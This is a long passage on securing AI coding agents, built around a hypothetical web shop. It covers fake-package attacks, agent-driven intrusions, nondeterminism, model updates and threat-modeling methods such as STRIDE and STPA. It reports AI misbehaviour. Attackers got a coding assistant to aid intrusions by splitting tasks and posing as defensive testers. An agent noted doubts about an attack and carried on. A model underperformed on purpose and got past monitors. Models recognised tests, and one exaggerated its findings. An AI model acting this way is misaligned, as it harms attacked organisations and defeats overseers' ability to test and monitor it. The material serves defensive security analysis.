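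These were plain questions to a model with no tools. An agent would try to install the nonexistent package, get an error and look for another, so it is safer than a model without tools as long as nobody has registered the name. Once an attacker registers it, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

Checking that a package exists is a weak defence. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer, and its classifier flagged 179 of the packages they suggested as invented. About half of these existed on PyPI, under lookalike names or with suspicious details. The classifier can be wrong, and one flagged name belongs to a Mozilla project, so not all of the packages that existed were malicious.

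### Attackers with agents

Agents have made software flaws easier to find and exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes an attacker 32 steps to control completely, starting from reconnaissance. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

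The simulations are easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI notes that its networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, that setting off an alert has no consequences for the attacker, and that the model starts with access to the network. The testers also told the model to attack. Still, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI's estimate of how long AI cyber capability takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI does not yet know whether this is a faster trend or a single jump.

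In the best-known case of criminal or state use of AI agents, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions per target.

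Outside researchers had good reasons to doubt Anthropic's report. Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders normally use to check such a report. The 80 to 90 percent figure was its own estimate, and because it sells AI for defence, it gains from a story about AI attackers. The report also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and claimed credentials that didn't work, which would have slowed the attackers down. Doubts about that campaign remain, but the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face largely removed the doubt that AI agents are capable of such attacks. OpenAI's agents broke in without a person choosing the steps, and Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion independently.

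Speed matters most in the days after a software maker announces a flaw, when attackers can study the fix and defenders haven't all installed it. Google's security company Mandiant estimated that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Most of that drop came before agents could do this kind of work, so AI can't be the main cause. The security company VulnCheck found evidence that 32 percent of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were publicly listed, so for those flaws even an instant response to the announcement would have been too late.

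### Agents that find and repair flaws

Defenders can use the same skills. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which autonomous systems searched large open-source projects for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but the 18 real flaws are strong evidence that the systems can find both.

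Models also often recognise flaws that they failed to avoid when writing the code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 70 percent of cases. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove flaws by finding inputs that trigger them, and reports that models identified 79 percent of the proven flaws in their own code. Six conventional scanners together missed nearly 98 percent of these proven flaws.

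A separate review step therefore looks worth the small overhead, but Sun and colleagues asked only about flawed code, so their figure doesn't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm about sound code. A reviewer who gets many false alarms soon stops reading them. Filtering them with AI can also hide real vulnerabilities. *The Agentic SDLC* (Anderson, 2026), an essay by a security practitioner, cites a study in which the best filter removed 93 percent of a scanner's false alarms but also hid 22 percent of the real vulnerabilities.

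Having a different model review the code may help. In Wu and colleagues' test, 44 percent of the tasks were solved securely by at least one of the six agents, while the best single agent solved 25 percent securely. This shows that models make different mistakes when they write code, but it does not yet show that one model will spot another's mistakes.

Most of the numbers on automatic repair come from companies that sell the tools. Anderson lists GitHub's claim that its automatic fixes speed up repairs threefold overall and twelvefold for database injection flaws, and the security company Snyk's claim of 80 percent accuracy. If Snyk's figure is right, one fix in five is wrong, so somebody still has to test the fixes.

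A correct fix also protects nobody until it reaches the live system. If the maker of the shop's PDF package announces a serious flaw on a Friday evening, an agent with permission to deploy could install the update, run the tests and release it within the hour, while a shop that waits for a reviewer stays exposed until Monday. The case for letting the agent act alone is strongest when, as here, the maker has published the fix and the change is small. By contrast, the invoice page could have waited until Monday without harm, and a reviewer might have asked which customers' invoices it shows.

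## Securing a model that is opaque and often replaced

A colleague can check the invoice page because it is ordinary code, but nobody can check the model that wrote it in the same way. The shop's developers can't read the model's reasons from its weights, which undermines code review. The same request can lead to different actions, which makes faults harder to reproduce. The provider also keeps replacing the model, which undermines certifying any one version. These problems are easy to confuse, but they have different causes.

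### Weights are not source code

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that its developer sets through training. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a model uses them to produce a token, which is a word or part of one. The model turns the context into a list of numbers and combines these with the weights to score every token in its vocabulary. Anyone who has the weights can follow this arithmetic. But no group of weights is labelled "ask before deploying", and the same weights can produce both the right clean-up command and the one that deletes 41,000 customers.

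Code review depends on connecting a line of code with what it does. A reviewer of the shop's deployment script can check whether the line that checks for a developer's approval is still there. A model has no such line, and reviewers can't try every possible output. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, roughly the length of the shop's database command.

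Interpretability research tries to identify which parts of a network's internal computation correspond to a concept or a goal. It can help to investigate a suspicion, but it can't yet show that a model has no harmful habits. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The shop is in a worse position than that team, because it rents its model and nobody has told it that there is something to find. Switching to a model with downloadable weights would only partly help, because developers often don't release the training data.

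### The same request, a different action

The scores give each token a probability, and the software that runs the model usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the shop's clean-up command should end in `email`, and the model gives `email` a probability of 99.5 percent and `last_name` 0.5 percent. About one run in 200 will then produce the wrong command because of a single token.

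Output may still vary at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model always choose the most likely token. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a September 2025 explanation by the company Thinking Machines Lab. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the batch size slightly changes the numerical results. The company removed this effect and got identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model, but the first version of its fix reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5 percent. Providers can therefore make output repeatable, but they have little reason to do so for every request.

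An agent's behavior also varies for reasons outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a web page or a database row can change even when the random draw is fixed. To replay one of the agent's runs, the shop would need the model version, the exact context, the list of tools, any notes the harness retrieved, and a recording of what each tool returned.

A developer normally investigates a fault by rerunning the same input, changing the code, and rerunning it to check that the fault has gone. If an agent's fault appears on average once in 200 runs, 20 reruns will miss it about nine times out of ten. After she changes the agent's instructions, 20 clean runs are therefore very little evidence that the change worked. Replaying the recorded run will reproduce the failure, but it won't show how often it would happen again.

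On some tasks, an agent's results vary widely between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that operates a computer through its screen, running on OpenAI's GPT-5. In ten attempts per task, it solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent every time. On about 42 percent of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A developer who tried each task once would have counted many of these as solved.

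Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score because its operator knows what to expect. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether the agent takes the same steps each time, since varying the steps makes the agent harder to audit and can cause it to fail in new ways.

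### What a clean test record is worth

As with repeated injection attempts, the chance that an agent with a failure rate of *p* completes *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

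| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A model that handles 40 bug reports a day could pass 300 tests without an error and still fail every two or three days. The true failure rate may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, so engineers also have to analyse the design. That analysis is easier for aircraft than for AI models because the regulator requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically.

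The bound also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the agent's later work. An attacker searches for a bug report that works and sends it again, rather than picking reports at random, so the average failure rate can be 1 percent even if one text succeeds almost every time. Conditions also change without an attacker, for example when the shop connects a new tool or the agent's memory fills with notes. Failures can come in clusters, because one false note can spoil every task that retrieves it. The test runs may not be independent either, because many of them repeat the same input. Running ten bug reports thirty times each gives good evidence about those ten but poor evidence about any other report.

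*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and report each measure separately. The shop's developers then can't lower the pass mark after seeing the results, and a high rate of fixed bugs can't make up for a forbidden deletion.

### A new version every few weeks

Certification applies to one version of a product. A customer can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that her copy of a program is the release the tester examined, but she can't do this with a model that runs on the provider's computers.

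*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of such changes, compared how well the March and June versions of GPT-4 could identify whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent. The June version called nearly every number composite, which was right about half the time because half the numbers were composite. It had also stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them. GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 50 to 76 percent. GPT-4's result is better evidence that its response to the prompt changed than that it lost the ability to calculate, but a customer whose software relied on that prompt would have received more wrong answers either way.

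Both models are long out of date, but more recent updates also make some results worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often a new version lost an ability the old one had when judging whether a document answers a search query. The rate was 22.6 percent from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, it was 4.8 percent with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another, so a customer's prompt affects how much an update breaks.

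A better average can hide such losses. If the old version solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new one solves 850, the new one may still fail 50 tasks that the old one solved. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested warning signs of these failures, such as low confidence in the new answer, on six updates of small open models. No single sign worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending risky cases back to the old model, but their method needs internal values that commercial providers don't expose.

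Safety also changes unevenly between versions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was less than half as exposed as its predecessor to one kind of attack involving child safety, but about ten times worse on persuasion. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found both gains and losses across eight releases. A security team therefore can't assume that its assessment of one version applies to the next.

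A model may sometimes change without a new version number. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the provider's systems, but random variation could also explain the result, and one pass followed by one failure isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

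Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks which model has the highest score on an index built from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 leaders, up to June 2026, led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days. A yearly security review would have been frequent enough when GPT-4 led, but at the more recent rate the lead changes about seven times between reviews.

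Epoch AI counts leaders from all companies and treats any higher score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, so a shop that stays with one provider will face fewer changes. But each new version resets the evidence from ordinary use. At 40 bug reports a day, the shop would complete about 2,000 in seven weeks. If none went wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.15 percent, and the developers would then have to start counting again with the new version.

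Developers can compare two versions of a model before switching. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of past requests and a fresh set of others. It defines drift as the share of requests for which the two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, passing the request to a person, or acting. If 30 of 1,000 old bug reports get a different outcome, drift is 3 percent and the developers have 30 cases to read. They should also run the old version twice to see how many outcomes differ by chance. Drift doesn't measure changes within one type of outcome. If both versions delete accounts but only one deletes the right ones, the developers will notice only if they also check the results.

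A provider's update can bypass a company's usual change approval because nobody at the company made the change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent as soon as the provider releases a new version and reinstating it only after fresh tests, with no exceptions for riskier agents. That is sensible if the new version takes over automatically. If the old version remains available, the company can keep using it while testing the new one, though this delays the move to a model that may resist injected text better.

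### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, usually gives the closest view of its reasons. In 2026, investigators learned from this text that one of OpenAI's agents had noted its doubts about the attack on Hugging Face and continued. Its tool calls alone wouldn't have shown those doubts.

But the model also generates the chain of thought, which doesn't have to match the computation behind the action. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, write that one way agents lack transparency is by giving reasons that don't match their actual process. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a 2025 paper that called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

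OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text.

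These findings rest mostly on tests in which the model had instructions to evade its monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be accurate, since a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. But if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the improvement may only mean that Astra's reasoning revealed less. Evidence from the model's actions, such as which files it changed, doesn't have this weakness.

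Astra's design worries some outside experts more than its test results do. It uses looped transformers, which can pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing anything, so more of the reasoning can happen without appearing as text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until no readable reasoning was left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep their reasoning readable. A company that does this alone puts itself at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for a common standard.

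### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note that researchers have found models recognising evaluations, which raises the suspicion that these models act differently in real use.

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a newer model is more robust or just better at recognising a test. The researchers tried to trick agents in simulated high-stakes environments into a hazardous shutdown. The newer GPT models almost never started one, a large improvement on their predecessors, but the experiment couldn't show which explanation was right. The researchers could look for signs that a model had recognised the test only where its reasoning was available, and for the GPT models it wasn't. A model that writes less revealing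 reasoning is therefore harder to test.

Suppose the shop's agent would misbehave in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.2 percent. The chance of 300 clean test runs is about 55 percent, compared with about 5 percent if it couldn't recognise tests, although the agent is no safer in real tasks. More tests of the same kind won't correct this, because the 3/*n* bound applies only to the agent's behaviour in tests.

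A model can also make the opposite error, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it mistook the real internet for a simulation. The shop can reduce both problems by testing with copies of real bug reports, the usual tools and a realistic database, though no test copy is perfect.

### Watching the agent at work

Monitoring after deployment covers the agent's real tasks and doesn't depend on knowing why the agent acts. The harness can count the rows the agent changes, the files it publishes and the addresses it contacts, and alert a developer when a number leaves its normal range. A command that deletes 41,000 rows would stand out, but an alert raised after it ran would be too late to prevent the deletion.

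Rao and colleagues based their report on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants had no trusted standard for monitoring methods, and often didn't know what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. It may also take a long time for anyone to find out whether a result was right, as with the flaw in the shop's invoice page. Logs are often scattered across systems, and people can't keep up with fast agents. The report collects experts' views and doesn't test which methods work.

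The shop and its provider each see only part of what the agent does. OpenAI has added misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at a "significant compute cost". OpenAI can look for patterns across many customers, but it doesn't know that this shop requires approval for changes to the order page. The shop knows that rule but can learn only from its own agent.

A monitor also needs a baseline of normal behaviour, and a new model version changes what is normal. *Recursive Governance* warns that the old baseline can then produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense of coverage. The shop should therefore collect a new baseline when it tests a new version.

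A model might also behave well only while it detects monitoring. This matters less if the monitoring covers everything the agent does, since the agent would have no unwatched moment to exploit. Syed and colleagues think the possibility of a model deliberately pretending to share its developer's aims is largely theoretical at current levels of capability.

### Staff and closed-source software are opaque too

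Organisations already depend on people and software whose inner workings they can't see. An employer can't read a bookkeeper's mind, and she may handle the same invoice differently from one day to the next. Most companies run software whose source code they have never seen. They limit the risk by restricting access, requiring a second signature for large payments and keeping records. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI and the risks of unpredictable autonomy*, Thomas Squeo of the consultancy Thoughtworks applies the same approach to agents. He would treat the agent as an untrusted component and have a separate system check whether each action it requests is within its permitted scope.

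Limits enforced outside the model work well even when the model is opaque. A database that blocks the agent from deleting customer records will do so whatever led the model to try. Such limits also work reasonably well when the model behaves differently from one run to the next, as long as the shop can state them in advance. But they can't cover everything, because the agent may need to edit the order page as part of its job and could still leave out a check.

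The comparison is weaker for attacks and updates. The shop's attacker can practise on a copy of its agent, but a fraudster can't practise on a copy of the bookkeeper. One injected text may also work on every business that uses the same model, while bookkeepers at different companies make different mistakes. A closed-source program usually stays the same until its owner installs an update, and a bookkeeper stays the same person, but the model behind the agent can be replaced overnight while the agent keeps its login and permissions. The shop could make the agent more like closed-source software by running a downloadable model on its own machines, where the version changes only when the shop's developers change it. It would then have to maintain those machines and probably accept a weaker model that is less resistant to injected text.

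## Building a threat model for a system that chooses its own steps

The shop's developers can't predict which steps the AI model will choose, but they can build a threat model before connecting the AI to the shop. According to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), a team typically draws a model of the system, uses a standard list of threat types to find weaknesses in it, and ranks them to decide what to fix first.

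### Data flows, boundaries and six kinds of threat

The drawing is usually a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element: outside parties such as customers, running programs such as the harness, stores such as the customer table, and the flows of data between them. The team marks every trust boundary that a flow crosses and looks for threats there. A common list for this step is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft. It is named for its six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each type violates a property the system should have (*TRACE*, 2026).

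Zhang and colleagues used STRIDE to decide which flaws to look for in OpenClaw's code. At each boundary they asked what data an attacker could send across it, what privileged operation could follow, and which component connected the two. For the shop's bug-report form, the data is the report's text, the operation is any tool call that the agent's credentials allow, and the connecting component is the part of the harness that builds the context.

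Here is the whole procedure for three of the shop's boundaries:

| Threat type and property at risk | A bug report enters the context | A tool call reaches the customer database | A change reaches the live shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (authentication) | A stranger writes in the name of the shop's developers | Another program uses the agent's database password | Somebody deploys with a stolen key |
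| Tampering (integrity) | Hidden instructions change the agent's task | Text from a report ends up inside a database command | A malicious package alters the shop's code |
| Repudiation (proof of who did what) | A customer denies having sent the report | The log shows the agent's account but not whose request led to the command | Nobody can show who approved the release |
| Information disclosure (confidentiality) | A customer pastes in her password, and the harness sends it to the model's provider | The agent reads addresses that its task doesn't need | An exported customer list lands in a public folder |
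| Denial of service (availability) | Thousands of fake reports use up the agent's budget | A slow query blocks the customer table | A faulty release takes the shop offline |
| Elevation of privilege (authorisation) | A stranger gets the agent to act with the shop's authority | A read-only account turns out to have permission to delete | Somebody uses an old key to avoid the approval rule |

Most of these entries would be familiar to anyone who has secured an ordinary website, and the old remedies apply. The method also has old weaknesses. *TRACE* notes that a large diagram produces a flood of threats, that the results depend on a good diagram, and that the method doesn't rank the threats. A companion scoring scheme called DREAD was meant to rank them, but its scores proved too subjective.

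### What the table leaves out

The diagram puts the first boundary at the bug-report form and treats the agent as a program on the trusted side. But harnesses often add a tool's output to the context, where it can influence all the reasoning that follows, as *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the agent opens a malicious report at step 5, the attacker may have shaped a database command at step 12 but couldn't have shaped the same command at step 2. The diagram shows both commands with the same arrow. Once the agent reads the report, the boundary has in effect moved from the form to the database, and it stays there until the session ends, or longer if the agent has saved a note.

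A team can allow for this by drawing the agent twice, before and after it has read outside text, and treating the second version as untrusted. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), an adaptation of STRIDE for AI systems, has analysts mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram, a useful warning that these boundaries hold only some of the time. The team still has to estimate how often they hold, and the injection tests show how much that depends on the attacker.

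The agent also decides which tool's output goes into which other tool. Four tools have 12 possible flows from one to another, and twenty have 380. A diagram of all 380 is unusable, but including only the expected flows leaves out the ones an attacker would want.

An agent can cause harm using only permitted steps. In the address-export attack, the agent is allowed to read the customer table, save a file in the repository and deploy the result. An analyst who checks each flow separately has no reason to forbid any of these steps. The threat table includes the exported customer list, but she would add that entry only if she already had the whole sequence in mind. Baek and colleagues count such sequences as a form of privilege escalation, because together the permitted operations produce a result that nobody authorised.

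The surname command does not fit naturally anywhere in the table. Nobody impersonated the agent, and its account was allowed to delete rows. An analyst could stretch "tampering" to cover the deletion, but she is unlikely to think of it while looking for attackers. *TRACE* makes the more basic criticism that STRIDE's categories cover neither who the actor is nor whether the action was authorised. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left failures of the model's judgement out of their audit, along with repudiation and most denial of service. That was reasonable for a search of source code, but a harness could pass such an audit and still run the surname command.

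The diagram also stays the same when the provider replaces the model, so nothing in it prompts the team to look again. One remedy is to record what each defence depends on. If the database blocks deletions, it will still block them after a model change, but a claim that the model ignores instructions in bug reports applies to only one version and can't be relied on once that version is replaced.

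### Lists, catalogues and layers

Several groups have published guides to the threats that STRIDE handles badly. The best known comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. In December 2025 it released a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, written with contributions from hundreds of experts (OWASP, 2025). The list links its first entries to real incidents. For example, it links goal hijacking to EchoLeak and tool misuse to a case involving Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Later entries include poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to others.

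The list gives the shop's developers ten things to look for, and the incidents are good evidence that at least some of them happen, but it doesn't show where in their own system to look. The last entry, "rogue agents", comes closest to the missing threat. But Auth0, a company that sells login software, summarises it as "compromised agents that deviate from their intended scope". That wording leaves out agents that nobody has compromised, as in the cases of the surname command and OpenAI's agents in July.

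MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The US non-profit MITRE built it to supplement ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary intrusion techniques. A team can use ATLAS to trace how an attacker might get from a first foothold to stolen data. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) argues that both catalogues describe concrete actions, such as opening a file or a network connection, and don't naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning. ATLAS also assumes an attacker, so a team that works through it won't come across the surname command. Its entries show that techniques exist, but they aren't evidence that using the catalogue helps teams find more threats.

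The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to the surrounding people and other agents at the top. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu applied it to an agent that monitors a computer network in *Securing Agentic AI* (2025). They identified ten threats, assigned each to a layer, and tested two on a working prototype. In one test they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second, and the agent's dashboard, which normally updated every seven or eight seconds, fell badly behind. In the other they tampered with the agent's log of past events.

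The tests confirm that both attacks work on this prototype. The results do little to justify a new framework, because STRIDE already has a category for each attack, denial of service for flooding and tampering for altering a log. Assigning threats to layers also seems harder than it looks. Zambare and colleagues list the main layer of each threat twice, and the two lists differ for four of the ten. Memory manipulation, for example, is in the model layer in one list and the agent-framework layer in the other. Two separate teams that know the system less well will probably be even less consistent.

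*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six threat types and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls. It also automates the analysis by having three models that can read images examine a system's diagram and a fourth combine their findings. The researchers used about 1,200 synthetic records to train and test the image models, keeping a sixth for testing. The paper claims a significant gain in accuracy and reports training curves and example outputs, but it does not report the share of threats correctly found. In one example, a model noticed only prompt injection before training, but afterwards also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. The curves show signs of overfitting, so the model may have learned its training examples too closely to do as well on new ones. It is too early to rely on the system, though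 the extra category might still help a human analyst.

It is debatable whether STRIDE needs an extra category. Novack (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, added two, "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding", and placed 7 of 25 OWASP threats in them, leaving 18 in the original six. *MCPThreatHive* relies on an earlier classification that fits all 38 threats from a Model Context Protocol list into STRIDE's categories, but the paper also criticises STRIDE for missing attacks on reasoning. These positions are compatible because almost any known threat fits under a word as broad as "tampering", but an analyst has to find the threat first. A new category is worth adding if it leads analysts to ask a question they would otherwise skip, and counting the known threats that fit the old categories can't show whether it does.

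### Unsafe actions instead of attackers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that analysts use on aircraft and self-driving cars. Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents often result from inadequate control of a system rather than a chain of broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that STPA can uncover losses that occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. This makes it a natural candidate for analysing harm that results from a series of permitted steps.

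*RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps. The team decides which losses and hazards it cares about, diagrams who controls what, identifies unsafe control actions, works out why they might occur, and turns the answers into requirements.

For the shop, one loss is that customers' records disappear. The corresponding hazard is a customer table that is missing real customers' accounts. In the control diagram, the developers give the agent tasks and permissions, and the agent sends commands to the database through the harness. As feedback, the database returns the number of rows it changed, and the agent writes a closing message. The diagram should also include the model's provider, because it can replace the model.

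STPA distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the command that deletes accounts, they look like this:

| The action is unsafe when | In the web shop | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | A customer asks the shop to erase her data, and the agent leaves her second account in place | An erasure request covers every account under the same email address |
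| The controller takes it | The agent deletes accounts that share a surname | No single command from the agent may delete more than a few accounts |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a duplicate account before moving its orders to the other one | The database refuses to delete an account that still has orders |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A clean-up breaks off halfway, and the agent reports that it has finished | The database carries out a clean-up completely or not at all |

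The second row contains the surname command, which did not fit in the STRIDE table. The team found it by asking when a deletion would be harmful, without having to imagine an attacker.

The next step is to ask why. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two groups of explanations. In the first, the controller issues an unsafe action. For example, the model might mistake a shared surname for a duplicate account and then run a test too narrow to reveal the error. A prompt injection or a new model version could lead to the same command. In the second, a sound action is not carried out properly, as when the agent sends the right command but the connection drops before the database finishes executing it.

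The limit on deletions holds in all the cases from the first group. *RL-STPA* describes the method as a worst-case analysis, which suits agents well because nobody has a good estimate of how often they misbehave. For the same reason, the method doesn't show the team which of the many unsafe actions it identifies to deal with first, which is a drawback when time is short. It is also laborious, and it misses any hazard that the team doesn't write down. If nobody lists "a customer can read another customer's invoice", the analysis won't find the missing ownership check.

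STPA has only recently been applied to AI systems, mostly in demonstrations. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes using STPA to find hazards and enforcing the resulting limits by tracking which data may flow where, but presents this as a vision. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted tools for safety analysis, treating the model, the automatic checks and the on-call engineer as controllers. It found hazards including an unlogged model call, two results silently attributed to different model versions, and a report emailed with errors still unresolved. These are concrete problems that a team could fix. But the same researchers chose the system and the method, and at least one of the hazards, an altered description that steers the analysis, is plain tampering, which STRIDE already covers. A better test would have two teams analyse the same agent,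 one with STRIDE and the other with STPA, and compare how many later incidents each had anticipated.

### Which threats researchers have tested

Threat models mix demonstrated dangers with imagined ones, usually without labels to distinguish them. To separate the two, Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and sorted the threats into 32 families. They then looked closely at the 22 studies that had carried out attacks on agents and published code, data or other material.

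Those 22 studies concentrated on prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. They gave less attention to attacks that continue across sessions, failures of human oversight, and weaknesses in how organisations govern their agents. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested several agents working together. Only seven tested a defence. Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of which covered only single agents.

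In the shop, the developers can find measurements for a malicious bug report, but much less on whether an attacker could wear down the developer who approves deployments by first sending her hundreds of harmless ones to approve. The lack of tests doesn't make that threat less likely, but the team has to rely on its own judgement when rating it, and should probably record that it did.

Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare because they can refer to different results. Baek and colleagues recommend separating three. If the shop's model writes that it will export the addresses, the attack has changed the model's response. If the model issues the export command, the attack has changed the agent's behaviour. The attack has a verified effect on the system only when the file appears on the website. A rate of 60 percent in one study may therefore be less alarming than 20 percent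 in another.

In one study, where an attacker altered the messages between agents, chains in which each agent passes messages to the next were especially vulnerable. In another, where the attacker tried to extract private data, chains were among the arrangements that leaked less. A shop choosing how to connect a triage agent to its maintenance agent can't take a general ranking of arrangements from either study.

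Baek and colleagues warn that the gaps they found apply only to the studies they selected. They required public material, which excluded other studies that may have tested the neglected threats. Ten of the 11 benchmarks also come from the same 22 studies, so they add little independent evidence. The pattern is still plausible, because testing one agent for an afternoon is much easier than testing several agents and their supervisors for a month.

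### Attackers with less skill and more time

Security teams often decide which attacks to ignore by asking whether anyone would bother to carry them out. A small company could reasonably leave out an attack that needed weeks of expert work, because experts had better targets. This reasoning is unsafe when agents can do part of that work.

The scoring method that Zambare and colleagues use shows where the assumption enters. They multiply likelihood, impact and exploitability, each on a scale from 1 to 3:

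*R* = *P* × *I* × *E*

Exploitability, *E*, measures how easily an attacker could carry out the attack. Manipulating the agent's goals scores 3 for likelihood, 3 for impact and 1 for exploitability, so *R* is 9. Overloading the agent scores 27, the maximum. If attackers get tools that make goal manipulation easy, *E* rises to 3 and both threats score 27, even though the system has not changed. The team should therefore date each rating of *E*, state what tools they assume attackers have, and revise the rating when those tools improve.

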